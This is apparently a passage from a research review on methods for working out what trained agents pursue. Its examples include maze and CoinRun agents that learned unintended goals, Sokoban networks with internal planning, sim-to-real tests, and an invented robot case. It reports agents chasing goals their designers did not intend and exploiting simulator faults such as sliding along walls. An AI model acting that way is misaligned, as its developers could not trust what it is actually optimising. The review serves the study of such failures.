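Mini and colleagues also measured how well they could redirect the mouse to a chosen square by editing the cheese channels. In mazes without cheese, they calculated the average probability per step that the mouse would take the direct path to that square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1 per cent of the time. The edits worked best for squares near the path to the top-right corner, so the mouse was probably still drawn to the corner.

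Another experiment changed the whole layer. The researchers recorded the layer's activity in a maze with the cheese and again without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In most of the mazes they examined, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector taken from one maze also worked in others if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

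This suggests that the subtraction stops the network from detecting the cheese without changing its goal. The eleven channels are similarly ambiguous, because a map of where the cheese is would be just as useful to a mouse that avoids cheese. *Neurobehavior of exploring AI agents* describes activity in a curiosity-driven agent that varies with the colour and nearness of objects. Such activity could help an agent approach an object, avoid it or predict what it will see next.

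The maze network experiments show more than decoding alone could, because marking a new place in the channels usually draws the mouse towards it. But they do not show what makes the mouse approach that place. To find out, a researcher would need to edit the network so that the channels still mark the cheese but the mouse ignores or avoids it.

The corner is even harder to find inside the agent. Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" from two versions of a maze, one with a path that reached further into the corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. They had found channels for the cheese, which the designers wanted the mouse to pursue, but they found none like them for the corner, the unintended goal. The corner is not an object in the picture, so there may be no single spot of activity to look for.

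### Which part of the agent has the goal?

An agent trained with a critic already produces a value estimate, a number that looks like a measure of what the agent wants and can be read without a probe. In CoinRun, this estimate was highest beside the end wall, with or without a coin. Langosco and colleagues also mapped which parts of the picture most affected the estimate, and the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, discussing earlier work, point out that such maps need support from experiments that change the picture.

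The experiment with the permeable wall provided that support, but the actor ran through the wall. Someone who had read only the critic would have predicted that the actor would stop.

Which of the two counts as the agent's goal depends on what an investigator wants to predict. Once training has stopped, the actor's tendency to move right is the better guide, because the critic has no influence on the agent's moves. If training resumed, the critic's estimates would affect which moves the actor became more likely to make, so an investigator would need to know both. The value estimate would be a much better guide to the behaviour of an agent that looks ahead and picks the move leading to the highest-valued position.

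### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that learns the game without a trained world model, yet plays as if it plans ahead. For example, it solves more levels when it has to wait a few steps before its first move. This behaviour could come from planning or from many learned rules of thumb.

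Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this design. They guessed that a plan would specify, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if the event won't happen. They recorded 3,000 episodes, labelled each square with what the agent later did there, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's activity at that square. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

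The decoded answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan matched the agent's later actions more closely. During training, the plans became decodable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra waiting.

The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to the activity at squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

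| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

How well the random vectors changed the agent's route varied widely, perhaps because many kinds of disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. The probe weights worked much better in every layer, which is good evidence that the decoded plans influence what the agent does.

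These levels were simple and purpose-built. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. It scored them by F1, which reaches 100 only if a probe neither misses a move nor predicts one that does not happen. The probe for the direction of boxes scored 86, and editing the activity it used changed the agent's action as intended in 49 per cent of cases. The probe for the agent's own direction scored 72, but editing worked in only 7 per cent. A probe for which box the agent would move next scored 74, but editing worked in only 5.5 per cent. A network can thus contain information that is easy to decode but has little effect on what the agent does.

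When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This is like a detour task, but inside the network. A decoded plan shows only an agent's intended route, but an agent that returns to a good route after an interruption behaves as if the end point matters.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 mark squares where the agent or a box will move in a particular direction. To test this, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their activity from the current picture. The solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of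 the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

This study also helps explain why edits to the agent's own direction worked well in the purpose-built levels and badly in the standard ones. The channels for the agent's movement affect its action only when it is not pushing a box, and in the purpose-built levels the agent walked a long way before reaching any boxes.

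Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how the network builds a plan by examining its weights. Positive activity starts next to boxes and targets and spreads one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it. When two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks trained with different random seeds.

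The mechanism revealed a difference between the training reward and what the network had learned. Training deducted 0.1 for every step, but activity in the path channels does not weaken on longer paths. The agent generally takes short routes because they usually connect a box to a target sooner, and it tends to follow the first connection made. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Inverse planning from ordinary levels would probably have led an observer to infer that the agent dislikes extra steps.

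They regard the network as a working example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The evidence that it builds and compares routes is strong. It is less certain what the agent is trying to reach, because targets in the game are always pink and the weights that start a path respond to colours in the picture. Knowing the mechanism does not show whether the agent would prefer a target of another colour or a pink square that was not a target, so someone would still have to test that preference.

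### Where will the forager be in 50 steps?

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues applied methods from neuroscience to an agent in a less orderly world. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators on a 96 by 96 grid, but it sees only a small window of the grid. Food grows in patches that run out and slowly refill. The agent learns by PPO and has a recurrent memory of 512 units.

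In each new arena, the agent first looped out from its starting point and back, then began to travel directly between patches it had already found. The researchers analysed its choice of patch 50 steps before each meal. It preferred patches it had visited recently and where it had seen more food, and avoided those where it had met more predators. This is useful evidence about its goals, and it comes entirely from behaviour.

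The internal evidence was that a linear decoder could use the current activity of the agent's memory to predict, better than chance, where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this "a strong indicator of planning" in a later article, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They point out that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans its route to food or decides step by step.

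Decoding alone does not fully distinguish them either. The researchers had also trained the agent to report its current position, and without that training the decoder did no better than chance. Knowing an agent's current position already helps a good deal in predicting where it will be in 50 steps, especially if it tends to follow familiar paths. The chance level was based only on how far the agent moves on average. A stricter comparison would use a decoder that is given the agent's true position and recent path but not its internal activity. The researchers also did not edit the agent's memory, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

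### A wrong turn or a wrong map?

An agent that takes a wrong turn may be pursuing a different goal, or it may be mistaken about where things are. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by judging an agent's moves against its own internal map. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that fetched useless keys, rather than a trial-and-error learner.

A small neural network was trained to decode what was in each square from the model's activity before the model began to reason. The network was right for about 70 per cent of squares. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, it was right for 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal.

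The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Many apparent mistakes might therefore be sensible moves based on a faulty map.

That figure needs a comparison because, with only four possible moves, some wrong ones will fit a blurred map by luck. Maps with similar errors from other runs would show how often this happens. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, at 86.9 per cent averaged over grid sizes. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted better than the real grid, but allowing more positions gives any move more chances to count as correct.

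It is also unclear whether the model acts on the decoded map. In preliminary tests, editing a single layer at the positions where the researchers decoded the map had no effect. Edits changed the model's actions only when they covered all layers at once, and only at certain other positions in the text.

The approach would suit the maze mouse well because experiments support the link between its map and its movement. In mazes where the mouse runs past the cheese, a researcher could check whether the eleven channels still mark the cheese. If they do, the mouse probably registered it and went to the corner anyway; otherwise, the mouse may have failed to see it.

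### What an internal search can miss

A probe can find only what researchers have thought to label. Bush and colleagues had good reasons to expect a plan made of directions on squares, because Sokoban takes place on a grid and the network's activity has the same layout. If the network had planned in some other form, their probes might have found nothing. Choosing candidate goals for inverse planning poses the same difficulty, and in both cases a failed search is weak evidence that a goal is absent.

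Reading channels directly means researchers don't have to choose labels in advance, but they still have to recognise what the channels represent. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels, and Mini and colleagues did not find all the circuits that make the mouse pursue cheese. Both networks are small; the Sokoban network has 1.29 million adjustable numbers. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that relatively little such work exists for robots.

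Looking inside helps with the perverse mouse, which wants to avoid cheese but always picks the worst way of doing so. Behaviour could never distinguish it from an ordinary mouse. If the perversity is real, the network should contain one part that ranks cheese low and another that reverses the ranking, and silencing the second part would make the mouse avoid cheese. If a thorough search finds only a signal that marks the cheese and a mechanism that moves the mouse towards it, calling the signal "badness" and the mechanism "choosing the worst" would only rename the parts. It would no longer predict that the mouse would avoid cheese if its planning improved.

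## Which tests suit which kind of AI learner?

Most behavioural tests change something in an agent's situation and check whether the agent responds. These tests make sense only if the change can affect whatever selects the agent's actions. Devaluing the cheese, for instance, cannot affect the frozen maze mouse. Before choosing a test, an investigator needs to know what the agent observes, what it remembers and whether it is still learning.

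### Four kinds of learner

A fixed network without memory, like the maze mouse, responds only to its current observation. An experimenter can offer it two objects, block its path, or separate cues that coincided in training, as long as each observation shows everything that matters. Hiding a banana in a box and swapping it for lettuce would be pointless, because the network cannot remember what went in.

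An agent with memory can adapt within an episode while its weights stay fixed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on a long series of problems with two levers. Each lever's chance of giving a reward changed between problems, and the network received its last action and reward as inputs. The researchers then fixed the weights and gave it new problems. It tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard learning algorithms. In a harder version with pairs of unfamiliar pictures, only 14 of 50 networks learned to pick the rewarded picture after a single trial. An experimenter should therefore check that an agent with memory adapts before relying on it to do so.

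Such an agent could take a devaluation test without retraining. In one variant, Wang and colleagues gave the network its reward-prediction error as an input instead of the reward. When they lowered that input each time a particular lever delivered a reward, the network chose that lever less often. This falls short of a devaluation test because the network learned about the loss by choosing the lever.

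Clearing an agent's memory and running it again shows where a change in its behaviour is stored. If the change disappears, it was in the memory, and if it remains, it is in the weights. Neuroscientists cannot reset an animal's memory this way. In *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) studied mice that learned which smells predicted which outcomes. They point out that behaviour alone often cannot show whether an animal's synapses have changed or it is relying on ongoing brain activity.

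If an agent plans with a world model, an experimenter can measure and edit the model's predictions. Lowering the reward that the model predicts for an outcome should change the agent's choices at once. But some agents use their world model only to practise during training and then act from an ordinary policy, so editing the model after training would not affect them.

Behaviour is a poor guide to whether an agent has a trained world model. Wang and colleagues tested a network on a task with two rooms. Suppose going left leads to room A 80 per cent of the time and going right leads to room B 80 per cent of the time. The agent goes left, ends up in room B and finds a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded actions will go left again, while one that uses the layout will go right. The network tended to choose as if it used the layout, although it had been trained by a model-free method.

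A robot that keeps learning can take all of these tests, and also the one that breaks the link between an action and its outcome. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), a simulated agent learned that pressing a lever earned 1 point half the time, while another action always earned 0.1. Pressing then stopped earning points, and the other action earned either 0.1 or 1.1. The researchers measured the agent's lever pressing after 750 trials of further training. A frozen agent without memory would have kept pressing, whatever its goal.

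| Test | What it needs | What a positive result shows | Likeliest false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference test | Options the agent can see and reach | A stable ordering of those options | It wants the object, when it responds to one easily seen feature |
| Separating cues | A skill that survives the change | Which of the separated cues guides the agent | That cue is the goal, when another cue moved with it |
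| Trade-off | A cost the agent met in training | How much of that cost it accepts | It values the object highly, when it is escaping a step penalty |
| Devaluation | Needs, memory or further learning | The action depends on the outcome's current value | It plans, when a stored record of where actions lead is enough |
| Detour or means-end task | A new obstacle that the agent can perceive | It can reach the same end in a new way | It worked out a route, when it followed a general routine |
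| Surprise | A world model or critic, and memory if anything is hidden | What the agent predicted | It wanted what it predicted |
| Inverse planning | A list of goals and a sound account of how the agent chooses | Which listed goal best predicts its movements | That goal is correct, when the correct one is not on the list |
| Editing the network | Access to its activity and a good guess about what to look for | The edited part affects behaviour | That part holds the goal, when it only detects the object |

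### What copies and records make possible

An experimenter cannot repeat an animal's first encounter with a test. Dawkins's caged hens changed their choice after a few minutes in the outdoor run, and she could not undo that experience. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can restore a saved state after every trial and put exact copies of the agent in every condition. The copies may still act differently because many policies choose actions partly at random, so the experimenter has to compare many runs.

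Schulz and Scheuber's standard for showing that an experience changed a machine is to compare the machine, under the same conditions, with an identical copy that did not have the experience. If the study measures learning, the copy also needs the same running statistics from the training procedure and the same store of past experience. Otherwise the two may learn differently for reasons unrelated to the experience being tested.

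An audit covered 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to AI systems or induced comparable states in them. To meet the audit's standard in full, a study had to compare the machine with an identical copy, show a change in what the machine could do or tended to do, and record how long the change lasted. Only 11 studies met the standard in full, 25 met it in part, and 7 had no comparison. Most used an identical copy, but most recorded only a questionnaire score or some other output. Studies of trial-and-error learners did better, with five of seven meeting the standard in full, but that is a small sample and the search may have missed others. Two language models coded the studies, and no person has checked their coding.

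Comparing an agent with an untreated copy shows that its history changed it, but not which part of the history was responsible. Schulz tried to isolate one part in an experiment with pairs of identical language models. Both models in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. A study of goals could use the same design. To test whether always seeing red crosses gave an agent its preference for red, researchers should give the control copy the same number of crosses and rewards but vary the colour of the crosses.

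Complete training records help researchers choose what to test, because researchers can search an agent's training levels for everything that coincided with reward. A wild bird's life has no such record, so nobody can count how often a particular sound accompanied food.

However, testing copies of one agent doesn't show how agents trained the same way can differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a thousand copies of that agent would give consistent results but a false picture of what the training usually produces.

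### What machines lack

A biologist who sees an unfamiliar bird digging can start with a short list of explanations, such as finding food, making a nest or taking a dust bath. The bird has to eat, its relatives dig for known reasons, and its habitat contains only certain things worth digging for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes how researchers study this evolutionary, developmental and ecological history along with the mechanisms behind behaviour.

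A maze network needs nothing to survive, and its only environment is the set of levels its designers made. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, recall that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked why, how and when a behaviour arose, and in what lineage. They note that artificial agents differ from animals in their design constraints and their interfaces to the world. An agent's training history is the closest substitute for a lineage, but it leaves many more possible goals open. Any feature that accompanied reward could have become the goal, even one that no animal would care about, such as the strength of one colour channel.

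Designers can give an agent a need, such as a hunger reading that food lowers. This determines what training rewards, but the agent may still learn to pursue something else that came with the food. Calling a penalty a "shock" also doesn't make it matter to the agent as a shock matters to an animal. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that comparisons between helpless rats and trapped agents assume that an uncontrollable failure means the same thing to both, which nobody has tested.

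Knowing a species also helps researchers understand its failures. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a test in which an experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted them. People have some idea of what distracts dogs because they live with them, but they have no comparable experience with neural networks. Failing a test is therefore even weaker evidence of a missing goal or ability in an artificial agent than in a dog.

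### Robots that learn from their tests

Testing a robot that is still learning can change what it pursues. If the robot receives its usual reward during tests that separate two goals, one such test in every 50 episodes could teach it the distinction the experimenter wants to measure. The same share of levels that separated two goals was enough to change the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Withholding the reward may instead teach the robot that its usual behaviour is no longer rewarded.

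The simplest solution is to save a snapshot of the agent and test it with learning switched off. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018), researchers froze their agents every 20 million frames and let them play 20 one-minute episodes of each test task. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) describes a schedule that alternates blocks of learning and evaluation, starting with an evaluation to get a baseline before any learning. *PATH-Bench* (2026) repeats one task as a probe and lets the agent update what it has stored only during the tasks in between, so changes in the probe score reflect those tasks rather than practice on the probe.

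Freezing works well for a preference test but rules out tests that depend on learning. For these, an experimenter could make three copies of the robot's software. One copy takes the test with learning on, one takes it with learning off, and one continues its ordinary work. If only the copy with learning on changes its behaviour during the test, it has learned from the test. Comparing that copy afterwards with the one that did ordinary work would show whether the test had a lasting effect.

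### From a simulated body to a real one

A robot's body and surroundings cannot be copied so easily. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a robot had to push and turn a polystyrene cube into a target position. The policy succeeded in 99.2 per cent of simulated episodes, but the real robot reached only 19 of 25 goals. The real cube often turned too far or not far enough, and its corners wore down, which changed its shape slightly in later trials. The robot pushed the cube out of the workspace twice, and an observer who didn't know about these problems might have thought it was trying to remove the cube.

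Simulated agents can also exploit faults in the simulator. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation models in a laboratory and in a simulated replica of it. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Some agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along the simulator's walls, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched a wall. Someone who watched only the simulation could have mistaken the sliding for an attraction to walls. Adjusting the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844, but the settings were chosen to raise it for these models, so it might be lower for others.

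In recent studies of robots that follow written instructions, how closely simulated performance matches real performance varies widely. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success at picking up objects. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared how five robot policies ranked in simulation and in reality, and found average rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.70, depending on the simulator. Further training in the best simulator raised its correlation to 0.875. Such training may help a developer rank policies, but it is risky for someone studying a policy's goals because it could change them.

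A policy may behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy that put a bowl and a spoon in place in all of its real trials and 80 per cent of its simulated ones. The real robot placed the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed several attempts. An observer might take those repeated attempts as evidence of a persistent goal, but they appeared only in simulation.

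A robot can score well without even sensing its surroundings. Cherep and colleagues describe simple oscillators that drive a robot's movements in a fixed rhythm without using its sensors. The oscillators were competitive with trained policies on the usual locomotion benchmarks. When researchers added sensor noise or moved from simulation to a real robot, the trained policies got much worse but the oscillators kept working. So neither a good score nor successful transfer to a real robot is evidence of a goal.

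One practical approach is to run thousands of trials in simulation and then repeat on the robot only the comparisons where the candidate goals predict very different behaviour. Smaller differences are hard to detect in a few real trials. For example, 19 successes in 25 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 to 91 per cent.

### An invented case: the forager and the blue block

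The following example and its numbers are invented. A simulated robot with a scoop on its front has learned by trial and error to bring blue blocks to a lit corner. Each episode has one blue block and a lamp in one of the room's four corners. Delivering the block to the lit corner gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.01. The block always starts between the robot and the lamp. The robot's policy is a network without memory, and its weights are now fixed.

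The forager delivers the block in 96 per cent of 1,000 new episodes, so it has the necessary skills. But it may be after blue things, blocks, the light or the end of the episode. The light is a serious candidate because a robot that drove straight at the lamp would scoop up the block on the way. Three tests separate the four hypotheses:

| Test | Blueness | Blocks | Light | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
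| Blue block off to one side | Fetches it | Fetches it | Drives straight to the lamp | Fetches it |
| Blue ball and red block | Takes the ball | Takes the block | Takes neither | No clear prediction |
| Nearby mat that ends the episode, blue block further away | Takes the block | Takes the block | Drives to the lamp | Drives onto the mat |

The experimenter starts by moving the block, because this needs no further training. The forager would fetch the block even if its goal were to end the episode, since no training episode ended when it reached the lamp without a block. Suppose it fetches the block in 91 per cent of episodes, and touches an invisible block in the same place in only 3 per cent. This rules out the light as its only goal. Driving to the lamp without the block would have counted against the other three hypotheses, provided the forager could see the block in its new position.

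Next, the experimenter offers a blue ball and a red block of the same size, at equal distances from the forager, and swaps their sides between episodes. Each differs from the training object in one respect, which helps to keep familiarity from deciding the choice. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), for example, a simulated robot told to pick up a pink brush went to a more familiar object, a banana, instead. Suppose the forager takes the ball in 88 per cent of episodes and the red block in 5 per cent. If it can see the red block, this rules out the hypothesis that it is after blocks of any colour. To check that it can, the experimenter puts the red block in its path to the ball. Steering round the block would show that the forager detects it.

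The network may also identify blue objects differently than a person does. White objects are as strong in the blue channel of a digital image as blue ones. If the forager fetched white balls as readily as blue ones, it would probably be responding to that channel alone.

The last candidate goal to test is the end of the episode, because the forager knows only one way to end it and needs further training to learn another. The experimenter makes two copies of the forager. One sometimes trains in empty rooms with a grey mat that ends the episode without a reward. The other trains for the same number of steps with a mat that does nothing. Both also train on ordinary episodes to keep their old skill. In the test, delivering the blue block takes 20 more steps than driving onto the mat. Those steps reduce the reward by 0.2, but the delivery adds 1, so an agent that pursues the training reward should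 deliver the block.

Suppose the copy retrained to learn that the mat ends episodes drives past the mat and delivers the block in 85 per cent of test episodes. Suppose also that, when the mat is the only thing in the room, this copy drives onto it 97 per cent of the time, while the control copy does so 4 per cent of the time. The retrained copy has therefore learned what the mat does, and ending the episode cannot be its only goal. If it had preferred the mat to the block, ending the episode would have become the best explanation, but only of the retrained copy's behaviour. The experimenter also repeats the choice between the blue ball and the red block with both copies, in case the extra training has changed their preferences.

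Of the four hypotheses, only blueness is left, but it is incomplete because the forager does not stop when it reaches something blue. The experimenter moves the lamp to the middle of a wall. If the forager takes the blue ball there, "brings blue things to the light" describes its behaviour better than "is after blue things". If it goes to a corner instead, the corner matters more than the lamp.

So far, these results describe one simulated agent. To claim that the training produces this goal, the experimenter would have to train more foragers with other random seeds and repeat the tests. If the agent were a physical robot, the lamp's yellowish light would weaken the blue in its camera image, so the robot might abandon the ball near the lamp because it no longer recognised the ball as blue. Repeating the trial under a white lamp would test this explanation before the experimenter concluded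 that the robot had a different goal.
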